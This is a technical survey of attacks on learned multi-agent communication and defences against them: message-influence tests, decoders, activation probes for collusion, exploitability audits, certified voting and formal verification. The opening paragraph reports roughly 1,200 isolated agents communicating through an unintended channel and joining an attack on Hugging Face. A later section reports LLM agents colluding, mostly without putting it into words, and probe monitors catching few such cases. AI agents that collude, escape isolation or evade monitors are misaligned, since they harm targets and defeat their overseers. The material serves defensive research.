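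In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unintended channel, and many of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not enabled this communication, but believes the behaviour generalised from training in which agents were allowed to work together. It also found that the behaviour became more common during one training run.

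### Whether a learned protocol makes attacks stronger

The main experiments on learned or planned group attacks have one gap in common.

| Study | Who decides on the attack | Do attackers exchange messages? | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Several jammers that learn at the same time | No | A single learning attacker |
| Lu, Liu and colleagues | A central calculation for two attackers | No | Random attack, no attack |
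| Yuan and colleagues | Virtual attackers with a shared critic | No | A single learning attacker |
| Lee and colleagues | One planner | No | Attacks on one agent at a time |

These experiments can't show that a learned protocol helps attackers, because none of the attackers had a communication channel. The studies of cooperative backdoors can't show it either. Gao's attackers divided the work in a way the researchers had fixed in advance, and Xiao's planted agents signalled to one another with a particular cue they had been trained to use. The insiders that disrupted consensus worked alone.

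There is some indirect evidence that a learned protocol could help attackers. Mathematically, a group of attackers is a cooperative team whose reward is another team's loss, so learned messages could help attackers as they helped Blumenkamp and Prorok's cooperative teams. Attackers would probably gain most when they observe different things, as in the last column of the example. However, defenders could intercept the messages, or treat them as a reason to look for signs of collusion in the agents' internal activity.

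Coordinated attacks threaten some defences more than others. The proofs for the generals' problem and for trimmed averaging hold however the Byzantine agents behave, up to a set number of them, so they already cover attackers that work together. Defences tested only against a lone attacker have no such guarantee. Xue's message filter, for example, was trained and tested against one hijacked agent at a time.

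## Testing what messages do and whether they can be exploited

Before deploying a trained team, an operator can test whether the messages in its protocol carry information, whether they change what the listener does, and whether someone could gain by changing them. The answers can differ, since an agent may send informative messages that nobody uses, and a team may depend on messages that no member has any reason to falsify.

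### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) introduced two terms that later work has adopted. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message makes it act differently than a blank message would.

Records of ordinary play can establish signalling but not listening. In the earlier example of a resource at site A or site B, suppose the sender sends "red" for A and "blue" for B. One listener can't see the resource and follows the message, while another can see the resource and ignores the message. The table shows where each listener goes, including when a tester swaps the message before it arrives.

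| Listener | At A, sender's "red" arrives | At A, tester substitutes "blue" | At B, sender's "blue" arrives | At B, tester substitutes "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the resource, follows messages | A | B | B | A |
| Sees the resource, ignores messages | A | A | B | B |

Without substitutions, both listeners behave identically, so no amount of recorded play can distinguish them. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives. In the example, the classifier would be right every time for both listeners, so this method would miss the difference between them.

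Lowe and colleagues instead use substitutions to compute a score, the causal influence of communication (CIC). For a situation s, it is

CIC(s) = Σₘ Σₐ p(m) p(a | m, s) log [ p(a | m, s) / p(a | s) ].

Here p(a | m, s) is the probability that the listener takes action a when the tester inserts message m, p(m) is the weight of that message, and p(a | s) is the listener's probability of taking action a averaged over messages using the weights p(m). The tester then averages the score over many situations. For a single situation, the CIC is the average of the influence bonus that Jaques and colleagues gave their senders.

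With equal weights, the listener that follows messages therefore still scores one bit, and the one that ignores them scores zero. A listener that goes to A 90 per cent of the time after "red" and 50 per cent of the time after "blue" scores about 0.15 bits.

Lowe and colleagues weight each message in the score by how likely the sender is to send it in that situation. If the sender always sends "red" when the resource is at A, only "red" has any weight there, and the score is zero even for a listener that follows every message. Equal weights avoid this problem. They also suit a security test better, because an attacker can send messages that the honest sender never would.

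The tester must also compare the effects of different messages within each situation before averaging across situations. Suppose "red" tells the listener to go to A, which is on its left when it faces north and on its right when it faces south. Over many episodes, "red" comes before left and right turns equally often, so the pooled data show no connection between message and turn, even though the message determines the turn in each situation. Lowe and colleagues point out that an earlier measure, instantaneous coordination, pools episodes in this way and can fail to detect that such a listener is using the messages.

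### Messages that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent's payoff depended on both agents' actions. The payoffs changed at random every round. Both agents saw all the payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time.

The agents seemed to be announcing their plans. Mutual information, which measures how well one variable predicts another, was about 0.5 between an agent's message and its own next action in games with four actions per agent. It was 0.008 for random messages.

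Yet the listeners hardly responded. In 97.9 per cent of these games, the CIC was within 2 per cent of the value it takes when messages have no effect. (That value is zero in the formula above, but the published scores start from the logarithm of the number of possible messages.)

Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The original messages could not influence the receiving agents, but they still predicted the senders' actions about as well as before, with a score of 0.487 compared with 0.510. The agents' average reward barely changed.

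Each agent's messages reflected its action because it used the same network layers to choose both. Those layers had learned to separate situations by which action was best, so this happened even when Lowe and colleagues did not train the message output. When they gave messages a separate network, the score fell to 0.124. The listeners had no use for the messages because they could already get about as much information from the payoffs about what the other agent would do.

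A protocol that looks meaningful can therefore be a by-product of the architecture. An attacker can't influence other agents by changing such messages, but an eavesdropper could still use them to predict the sender's actions.

Switching off a trained team's channel is a poor test of whether the team needs it. Lowe and colleagues note that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input, such as blank messages, even if the real messages carried no useful information. They recommend training two teams from scratch, one with a channel and one without.

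*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) compares agents' rewards with and without a communication channel. Its senders learn messages from which a decoder can reconstruct what they observed, so training directly encourages signalling. In one game, adding the channel raised these agents' average reward by 0.807, but it produced no measurable gain for agents that learned to communicate from reward alone.

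Even a gain after retraining may not come from communication. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that a channel adds capacity to the network, which can help agents learn even if they don't communicate. A third team that trains with scrambled messages would control for this, because it has the same network but no usable channel.

Retraining measures how much a channel helps a training method, whereas substituting messages tests the particular team that an operator will deploy. But the basic CIC measures only a message's effect on the listener's next action. If the listener might store a message and act on it later, the tester has to continue the episode after each substitution and compare the outcomes.

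### What decoding can reveal

A high CIC shows that a message influences the receiver's actions, but not what the message means. To find out, a tester can train a decoder, like the one Blumenkamp and Prorok used on their selfish agent's messages, to recover senders' observations from their messages. A simulator supplies both the messages and the observations. After checking the decoder's accuracy on messages not used in training, the tester compares what the decoder recovers from each sender with what that sender actually observed.

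A decoder trained on honest messages may misread a different sender. Suppose a new agent reverses the team's code, sending "blue" for A and "red" for B. The team's decoder gets every message wrong, but a decoder trained on the new agent's own messages gets every one right. The tester needs both results, because the first approximates how the team's listeners will interpret the messages and the second shows whether the messages contain the information at all. In this example they do, but they would mislead any listener that uses the team's code.

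A readable message can also be false. In a simulator, testers can check it against the facts, but after deployment the sender may be the only agent with access to them. Decoding is therefore more useful for testing a team before deployment than for catching false messages as they are sent. Successful decoding also doesn't show that listeners use the information, because the decoder may pick up details that they ignore.

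An outsider may not have the agents' observations. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, try to infer them from messages and actions, assuming that the agents behave optimally. In their task, a speaker sees a goal on a grid and tells a listener how to reach it. On a four-by-four grid, if an optimal listener moves right twice and then up, the goal must be in the two right-hand columns and the top three rows, which leaves 6 of the 16 cells. If the same message always refers to the same goal, other episodes with that message can narrow the choice further.

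This method assumes that the agents are rational and cooperative, but an auditor looking for a self-interested sender can't assume that. Cope and McBurney also show that a task can have several equally good protocols. For example, one speaker might name the goal while another names only the next direction. If the decoder's candidate strategies don't include the one the team uses, its inferences can be wrong.

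### Detecting collusion from internal activity

Some collusion leaves little trace in messages, so testers may look for it in the agents' internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish language-model agents instructed to collude from honest ones. The probe is a simple classifier that scores each agent using its activations, the numbers its network computes internally. The researchers then tried several ways of combining the evidence from all the agents into one verdict on the group.

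Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts. The training part contains 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes on a decision. Each scenario runs once with honest agents and once with two members who have secret instructions to push for a particular option. Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 collusive runs in which both members coordinated and voted for that option. The other two parts test whether detection carries over to new settings. One has six kinds of task, including code review and news writing, and the other is a blackjack game in which two players secretly share information.

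The table gives results for one model, Qwen3-32B. Each figure is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen collusive run above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which nobody told the agents to collude.

| How the method combines the agents | Committees | Six other tasks | Blackjack | Emergent collusion |
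|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of any agent | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Gap between the top two scores and the rest | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Classifier using the average and spread of the scores | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Classifier using all the agents' activations | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Similarity between the agents' activations | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The blackjack result is the most impressive because the conversation contained few signs of collusion. Claude Sonnet 5, given the transcripts and examples from the committee scenarios, detected only 11 of the 20 collusive games.

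In the emergent case, pairs of agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software bug kept them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded by accepting work anyway, and the agents put the coordination into words in only two of those rounds. Three of the five methods did no better than chance. The probes may have learned to recognise agents that are following an instruction to collude, and these agents had no such instruction. The labels are also uncertain, because Rose and colleagues could not tell how many agents had colluded deliberately and how many had judged badly.

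Even for instructed collusion, the averages overstate how well a monitor would work in practice. On the six other tasks, with the larger model Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38 per cent of collusive runs at a threshold that falsely flagged 1 per cent of honest runs. If 10 runs in 1,000 involved collusion, this monitor would flag about 4 of them and about 10 honest runs.

Results also depended on group size. The gap method's score on these tasks fell from 0.88 when two of four Qwen agents colluded to 0.58 when two of eight did. No method was best in every setting, so an operator would have to choose one without knowing which would work.

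Rose and colleagues did not test teams trained by MARL. The operator of such a team can usually access every agent's network, but also needs examples of misbehaviour to train a probe. Agents trained to exploit the team could provide these examples.

### Training an agent to exploit the team

The direct way to find out whether someone can profit from changing messages is to train an agent to do it. An audit of this kind has four steps:

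1. Freeze the team's policies and record each agent's average reward.
2. Replace one agent with a new one, block its outgoing messages, and train it on its own reward.
3. Train another replacement in the same way, but let it send messages.
4. Run both replacements in new episodes, and compare their rewards and their team-mates' rewards with the original figures.

Freezing the team makes its behaviour a fixed part of the environment, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train the replacement. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses the same approach to look for weaknesses in game-playing programs.

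The two-site example shows why the audit needs both replacements. The sender earns 0.5 if it is honest, 0.75 if it is silent and 1 if it lies, so half of its gain over honesty comes from withholding information and half from sending false messages. A message filter could prevent at most the second half.

Blocking messages can distort the comparison, because a frozen listener may react strangely to blank input. The auditor can instead send it messages from unrelated honest episodes, which look familiar but carry no information about the current one. In the example, the listener would then go to the right site half the time, and the sender would again earn 0.75. The auditor can also add Piazza and Behzadan's control, in which the self-interested agent sends correct messages.

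The audit should report the team-mates' loss separately from the replacement's gain. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's path-planning task, for instance, the selfish agent's messages made its team-mates lose many times what it gained.

### Why the result is a lower bound

The exploitability of a team by agent i is

Eᵢ = max Jᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where Jᵢ is agent i's expected return, πᵢ is its expected policy, π₋ᵢ stands for the frozen policies of the others, and the maximum covers every policy π′ that agent i could adopt. An audit puts a trained policy in place of the best one. The trained policy can't earn more than the best one, so the measured gain can't exceed Eᵢ, apart from sampling error. A large gain therefore proves that the team has a weakness, while a small one may only mean that training failed to find it.

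In small games, a computer can calculate the best response exactly, so Timbers and colleagues could check how much their learned exploiters missed. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, exploiters that used neural networks found between 86 and 97 per cent of the possible gain.

Larger games gave less reassuring results. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat an early version of an AlphaZero program but not later ones. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against the later versions and so had no reward to learn from, which means its failure doesn't show that those versions were safe. In Go, their program had won every test game against two established opponents, but an exploiter learned to beat it by steering games into final positions that the program wrongly evaluated as wins. Good results against ordinary opponents are weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit.

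Different exploiters also find different weaknesses. Against a poker player that always calls, the learned exploiter found 69 per cent of the possible gain, while an older method built specifically for poker found 99 per cent. Against a player that acted at random, the learned exploiter found 99 per cent and the older method 65 per cent.

An auditor should therefore try several methods and report the largest gain. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three exploiters with different methods and takes the best. The highest of several noisy results tends to overstate that exploiter's true gain, so the auditor should test the best exploiter again in new episodes.

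Weak exploiters can also make comparisons between policies misleading. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested agents for the board game *Diplomacy*. Agents from two of its training methods looked less exploitable than one trained by imitation when they faced a simple exploiter, but the difference was less clear against the best exploiters found.

More training and better methods can raise the lower bound, but a failed search cannot establish an upper bound. Establishing one requires a proof that covers every attack in a given class.

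### What to vary and when to repeat the audit

An exploiter learns only the attacks that its reward encourages. If agents don't have to share the resource, for example, a self-interested sender gains nothing by lying, so the audit finds no problem, but a hostile sender could still mislead the listener every time. Auditors should also train exploiters to minimise the team's reward and to cause the outcomes the operator most wants to avoid.

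Each exploiter also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If a run has a 30 per cent chance of finding an exploit, three runs will all miss it about a third of the time, but ten runs will all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. Extra seeds help little if the chance is close to zero, as it may have been in chess. Starting the exploiter from a better policy may help more. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), the exploiter starts as a copy of the policy under test. In a team that communicates, such a copy would already use the team's communication protocol.

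The agent's role also matters. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained a separate exploiter for each player's position in the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a learned team, a scout whose reports everyone uses may be able to do far more damage than an agent that mostly receives messages.

A larger team can be harder or easier to exploit, because one false message has less effect on an average of many, but there are more possible groups of attackers. An audit that replaced one agent at a time would have found nothing in the earlier example, where two hijacked agents had to shift their messages at the same moment. A team of ten has 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three, so auditors may have to concentrate on the most influential agents.

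An audit's results apply only to the exact policies tested. The *Diplomacy* exploiter trained against an imitation of the main program that took less compute to run. It scored at least 42 per cent against the imitation, but the original was almost certainly harder to exploit. Retraining a team also produces new policies, and their messages may differ even if performance stays the same, because several protocols can work equally well.

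Every time a team is retrained, it needs a new audit with newly trained exploiters. The old exploiter may fail only because its false messages no longer fit the new code, and a newly trained one might still succeed. Decoders and filters can also become outdated, as happened to the message filter that Piazza and Behzadan tested.

This takes a lot of compute. Piazza and Behzadan trained their self-interested agent for 6 million steps, as long as the original team of five. An audit that tested all five positions with every combination of three rewards, five seeds, and messages blocked or allowed would take 150 training runs of that length.

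## What formal verification can prove about a learned protocol

Formal verification aims for what training exploiters can't provide, a proof about every attack or every course of events in a stated class. For a learned protocol, there are three different claims that such a proof might establish:

- A listener's action stays within stated limits when an attacker changes a few of its messages.
- A team whose members all behave as trained is safe, for example because its robots collide in fewer than 1 per cent of missions.
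- No agent or group of agents can raise its reward by deviating from the protocol.

None of these claims implies another, as the earlier example with a resource at site A or site B shows. Except where noted in the table, the sender goes to the resource, and both agents share its value if both arrive.

| Arrangement | Listener's action is stable under a false message | Both agents reach the resource if they behave as trained | Sender can't gain by deviating |
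|---|---|---|---|
| The listener follows the message | No | Yes | No |
| The same, but each agent that arrives gets the full value | No | Yes | Yes |
| The listener always goes to A | Yes | No | Yes |
| The listener always goes to A, and the sender always goes to B | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, the sender earns 0.5 on average but could earn 0.75 by going wherever the resource is.

### Voting over small sets of messages

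Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, prove that a listener's action stays within limits even when an attacker arbitrarily changes some of the messages the listener receives. Mao and colleagues later included this method, AME, in their comparison.

During training, a listener uses only k of the messages it receives at each step, chosen at random. After training, it runs the same policy on every possible set of k messages. It then takes the most common action if actions are discrete, or the median of each number that makes up the action if they are continuous.

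Suppose a listener receives eight messages and k is 2, which gives 28 pairs. If two senders are bad, the six honest messages form 15 clean pairs, and the other 13 pairs contain at least one bad message. With three bad senders, only 10 pairs are clean.

For continuous actions, the proof requires more than half of the sets to be clean:

choose(M − C, k) > ½ choose(M, k),

where M is the number of messages, C is the number of bad ones, and choose(M, k) counts the sets of k messages among M. Two bad senders meet this condition because 15 is more than 14. If the listener sorts the 28 suggestions for one number, the 13 from contaminated pairs are too few to push the middle of the list past all the clean ones. The median therefore lies between the lowest and highest values that clean pairs suggest. With three bad senders, the 18 contaminated pairs can move the median anywhere.

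Smaller sets tolerate more bad senders, but each vote then uses less information. The table shows this trade-off for eight messages.

| Messages per set | Number of sets | Clean sets with 1, 2 and 3 bad senders | Bad senders the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7, 6, 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 21, 15, 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 56 | 35, 20, 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 35, 15, 5 | 0 |

For discrete actions, the proof requires the winning action to have more votes than there are contaminated pairs, which means at least 14 here, so that at least one clean pair must have voted for it. Having more clean pairs than contaminated ones doesn't guarantee this, because the clean pairs can split their votes. If the 15 clean pairs split evenly between three directions and all 13 contaminated pairs vote for a fourth, the fourth wins with 13 votes to 5 for each of the others.

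The listener can check whether the guarantee applies at each step by counting the votes. If at least 14 of the 15 clean pairs agree, the attacker can't block the guarantee. With three bad senders, the winner needs 19 votes but can get only 10 from clean pairs, so the attacker may be able to block the guarantee at will.

### What the voting guarantee leaves open

Even with this guarantee, an attack can change the listener's action. An action could get 14 votes from the 13 contaminated pairs and one clean pair, while the other 14 clean pairs split their votes between two alternatives. That action would then win and pass the check.

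The range for continuous actions can also include bad choices. Sun and colleagues point out that if clean messages suggest driving at 40 or 50 miles per hour, 45 should be safe too. But suppose some clean pairs tell a robot to pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. If the contaminated pairs all suggest going straight ahead, the median action can be within the guaranteed range and still drive the robot into the obstacle.

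Sun and colleagues also derive guarantees about reward. For discrete actions, if their conditions hold at every step, the total reward under attack can't fall below the lowest total the listener could get without an attack when it acts on one random set of messages at each step. They suggest estimating this minimum by running the policy, but a sample of episodes can easily miss the worst case. With 28 pairs to choose from at each of 200 steps, there are 28²⁰⁰ possible sequences.

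For continuous actions, the guaranteed value is the listener's normal value minus

(ε_R + γV_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the clean range, ε_P measures how much their next states can differ, and V_max is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.99, an ε_P of just 0.01 makes the subtracted amount at least 0.99 V_max, which leaves almost no guarantee. In a deterministic environment, ε_P reaches its maximum of 2 if two of these actions lead to different states, and the bound then provides no guarantee.

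Large teams pose another problem because the number of sets grows quickly with team size. The listener can use a random sample of sets instead, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability. If it samples 7 of the 28 pairs and two senders are bad, there is a 59 per cent chance that most of the sampled pairs contain no bad sender. The chance of this happening at both of two steps is about 35 per cent. Sun and colleagues criticise an earlier method for this weakness in long tasks.

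Like averaging, voting protects a listener only if honest messages contain overlapping information. If the right decision depends on combining two particular messages, only one of the 28 pairs contains both, and the other 27 can outvote it.

### Tests of the voting defence

The main experiments used two tasks. In one, nine agents looked for food and told each other where it was. In the other, ten distributors shared what customers had ordered, to help each other decide how much to restock. With k = 2, the proof covers up to two bad messages in both tasks. One of the attackers learned to minimise the victim's reward.

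Listeners that voted earned about as much reward with one or two attackers as with none. With three, they still did better than undefended listeners and listeners trained against learned attackers, both of which sometimes did worse than agents that didn't communicate. However, Sun and colleagues say the defence also works when the vote count is too low for the guarantee, so these results don't show how often the guarantee applied.

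The messages in both tasks had fixed, hand-designed meanings. Only one further experiment used learned messages, with nine agents that each looked at small patches of a handwritten digit and worked together to identify it. Voting again gave much better protection than the alternatives, but the proof covers this case less well because the condition counts only messages that the attacker changes directly. The agents fed incoming messages into a memory that also shaped their later messages, so a false message could affect every vote at the next step, and honest senders could pass on its effects.

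### Limits on small changes and on chosen answers

Other certificates allow an attacker to change more of the input, but only slightly. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the policy chooses its top two actions with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the top action can't change as long as the total change to the input is less than

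(σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.64. An attacker could shift each number in a 32-number message by 0.11 without changing the action. A hijacked sender that replaces the whole message can easily exceed this limit.

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes a limit for each agent on how much its observations can change without changing its action. The team's limit is the smallest of these. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the method to language-model agents, whose decisions stay the same if the information from their neighbours changes by a small enough amount.

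A more recent guarantee, like that of the voting defence, holds whatever malicious agents send. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) consider a manager that gives several language-model agents the same subtask and picks one answer. Their rule converts each answer into a vector and chooses the one most similar to a large enough group of the others. They prove a lower bound on the chosen answer's similarity to the correct one, and an upper bound on its similarity to the answer an attacker wants.

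These limits are useful only if most agents are honest and their answers cluster near the truth. If honest agents share a misconception, the rule will favor it. Two answers that differ by one digit may also have nearly identical vectors, so similarity does not establish correctness.

### Checking a listener's network directly

Neural-network verifiers can check whether any input in a given region leads a listener to a forbidden action, without changing how the listener makes decisions. To study a false message, a tester can fix the listener's observation and let one message take any permitted value.

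If messages are discrete, a tester can check them all without a special tool by running the network on every possible combination. With 128 symbols, this takes 128 runs per observation for one message, 16,384 for two, and about 268 million for four.

A continuous message has too many possible values to try one by one. Some verifiers search for an exact answer, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster verifiers calculate a range of possible scores for each action across a whole region of messages. If the forbidden action's range lies entirely below another action's, this proves that no message in the region can make the forbidden action score highest. If the ranges overlap, the verifier splits the region into smaller parts and repeats the calculation on each.

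*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) found that the faster verifiers scaled better on a set of small policies for tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. Mapping every unsafe input is harder. For one aircraft-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds.

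Most of these tools check one decision at a time. A policy can pass at every step and still lead to an accident later, because small errors add up. Many communicating agents also have a memory, so verification requires working out which memory states can occur. Current methods often include impossible states, which causes false alarms.

Marzari and colleagues propose checking each member of a cooperative team separately, but they leave open when this is enough to show the whole team is safe. For example, two robots at opposite ends of a narrow corridor might each be allowed to move forward, but they will collide if both do. Hostile agents make the problem harder because the proof has to cover their worst possible behaviour.

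### From a trained team to a model checker

Another way to study a whole team is to replace its networks with simpler copies. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, by Farooq and Iqbal, does this for simulated drones that search for three targets on a 20 by 20 grid. Each drone can send one of 128 symbols to others within eight cells, and a mission lasts up to 200 steps. The process has four stages:

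1. The researchers turn each drone's situation into 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the symbols it has received.
2. They train a decision tree to copy the drone's actions. A tree is a series of simple tests, for example whether a target is within 3.5 cells, that ends in an action. Each tree learns from 100,000 recorded decisions and has about 1,800 tests.
3. A program translates the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker that computes the probabilities of events in systems with random behaviour. The model uses only whole numbers, so "within 3.5 cells" becomes "squared distance at most 12".
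4. PRISM checks the model against 18 precisely stated properties.

With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the network in 97.9 per cent of sampled situations, a measure called fidelity. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations reached 78.2 per cent. Adding features about positions raised this to 89.4 per cent, then features about messages raised it to 94.7 per cent, and features about the task raised it to 97.9 per cent.

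A model of all five drones together would have too many states, so PRISM checks collisions one pair at a time. During each check, a statistical model estimated from 1,000 simulated missions represents the other drones. By the union bound, the chance that at least one pair collides can't exceed the sum of the chances for all the pairs, even if collisions are related. The sum covers 10 pairs for five drones and 21 for seven.

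The team satisfied 16 of the 18 properties, including all five safety properties. The computed collision probability was 0.3 per cent, below the 1 per cent limit. The team failed two performance properties. Its chance of finding all three targets within 200 steps was 43.8 per cent, below the required 50 per cent, and its members didn't specialise in different roles often enough.

The type of message made a large difference:

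| Messages | Fidelity | Properties met | Time for five drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 97.9% | 16 of 18 | 52 minutes |
| Continuous, with learned attention to senders (TarMAC) | 86.3% | 14 of 18 | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| Continuous, averaged (CommNet) | 84.7% | 13 of 18 | 2 hours 48 minutes |

PRISM needs a finite number of states, so Farooq and Iqbal sorted the continuous messages into 128 groups. This grouping doesn't seem to be the main reason for the lower fidelity, because decision trees that used the ungrouped messages reached only 85.1 per cent. Decision trees may be poor at copying how a network responds to continuous messages, in which case another kind of copy might do better.

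Checking seven drones with discrete messages took 3 hours and 46 minutes. The paper also gives a formula for how the time grows with team size, but it predicts about 400 minutes for five drones when the check took 52, so it does not reliably estimate the time for larger teams.

### Whether the result applies to the real networks

A fidelity of 97.9 per cent leaves many chances for a tree and its network to diverge. If disagreements were independent, a tree would match one drone's network for all 200 steps only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Farooq and Iqbal prove a bound on how much this could matter:

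p ≤ p̂ + Hε,

where p is the network's probability of an unsafe event, p̂ is the tree's, H is the number of steps and ε is the share of disagreements. For collisions, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Every probability is at most 1, so the bound says nothing, as the paper acknowledges. To keep it below the 1 per cent limit, fidelity would have to be about 99.997 per cent.

The argument for applying the result to the networks therefore depends on simulation. In 10,000 simulated missions, drones controlled by the original networks collided 0.2 per cent of the time. For the three safety properties compared, the networks and trees differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The simulations are good evidence that collisions are rare in ordinary use, but obtaining that evidence does not require the trees.

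The paper also reports two success rates that are hard to reconcile. In the same comparison, the networks have a 48.2 per cent chance of finding all three targets within 200 steps. Elsewhere the paper reports a task success rate of 73.8 per cent, although it defines mission success as finding all the targets and ends every mission after 200 steps.

An operator could avoid the gap between tree and network by letting the trees choose the drones' actions. The trees' fidelity to the network would then no longer matter, but a neural network would still choose the messages, because the paper describes trees only for the part of the protocol that turns observations and messages into actions.

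The statistical model of the other drones also introduces error. Farooq and Iqbal put this error at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair, or at most 1.68 points for 21 pairs. That bound alone exceeds the 1 per cent limit, although they write that the total remains well below it. Adding the computed probability of 0.41 per cent for seven drones gives a total of up to 2.09 per cent. For five drones, the same calculation gives 0.3 + 10 × 0.08, or up to 1.1 per cent.

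The figure of 0.08 is questionable. It is how much the whole team's collision probability changed in a test that halved the data, so multiplying it by the number of pairs may count the same error many times. The error could also be larger than 0.08, because one test can't establish a worst case. As future work, the paper proposes using ranges of probabilities instead of single estimates, which would make the argument more reliable. It predicts that this would raise the collision bound for five drones to about 0.8 per cent.

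The union bound also becomes less useful as teams grow. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and if each pair had a 0.03 per cent chance of colliding, the sum would be 1.35 per cent. The team would fail the check even if its true risk were below 1 per cent.

### Adding an attacker to the model

The drone study assumes that every drone behaves as trained, that messages arrive unaltered and that starting positions are random. Farooq and Iqbal state that the results don't cover starting positions chosen by an adversary. Their software can check other random distributions of starting positions, but a few positions could still be very dangerous even when the average risk is low.

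Model checking could in principle account for an attacker. In the current model, every event has a fixed probability. If one drone could instead send any symbol at each step, PRISM could compute the highest collision probability that any choice of symbols produces. Within the model, that result would cover all message attacks by that drone.

The other parts of the process would then need more work. The trees were trained on honest messages, so their fidelity under attack is unknown, and the statistical model of the other drones is based on missions without attacks. Checking one pair at a time could also miss an attack that misleads several drones together.

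### Proving that nobody gains by deviating

To prove that no agent gains by deviating, a verifier needs an upper bound on exploitability. Computing this bound requires a model of the environment, the other agents' policies and the rewards. The verifier's search must cover every policy the deviating agent could adopt.

In the two-site example, a verifier can list every policy the sender could follow. The sender sees one of two situations and in each picks one of two messages and one of two sites, which makes 16 policies. Under the best one, the sender goes to the resource, names the wrong site, and earns 1. An honest sender earns 0.5, so the exploitability is exactly 0.5. Choosing among the policies at random can't do better, since it only averages their rewards.

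Larger problems have far too many policies to list, but the search is easier against a frozen team, because the team is then a fixed part of the environment. If the deviating agent could also see the full state of the world, a computer could find its best policy by working backwards from the last step, without listing every policy. Extra information can't lower the best achievable reward, so that policy's reward is an upper bound on what an agent that sees less could get. A small bound would prove that such an agent can get little reward by deviating, but a large one might only reflect the extra information.

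The number of states remains an obstacle. In the drone study, a single drone's variables allow about 94 million combinations. Pairs of drones that behave as trained reach few of these, so PRISM has to consider only about 160,000 states. A drone that can do anything would probably reach many more.

The result also depends on having the right rewards. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes three cars that meet at a junction, where each can proceed or yield. The table shows the cars' payoffs in two cases.

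| What the cars do | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars 1 and 3 proceed, car 2 yields | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| All three proceed | −1000 | −1000 | −100 |

When car 2 yields and the other two proceed, no car can gain by changing only its own action, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. But if car 2's driver is reckless and values all three cars proceeding at −4.5 instead of −1000, car 2 does better by proceeding, so getting this one payoff wrong in the model would invalidate the proof.

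Even with the right numbers, the proof doesn't protect against a hijacked car. Car 2 has no selfish reason to proceed, but an attacker controlling it could cause a crash that harms the other two far more than it harms the attacker.

### Groups that deviate together

A proof also has to cover groups of agents. A team of ten has 1,023 possible groups, counting single agents, and each needs its own search. The verifier has to decide what counts as a gain for a group. In Aumann's strong equilibrium, a standard concept in game theory, no group can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. If two agents can deviate so that one gains 3 and the other loses 1, the protocol can still be a strong equilibrium because one member is worse off, but someone who controls both agents would gain 2.

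*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) adapts strong equilibrium to systems that contain Byzantine agents, altruistic agents that always follow the protocol, and rational agents that deviate when they benefit from it. These categories suit learned teams, which may contain hijacked, cooperative and self-interested members.

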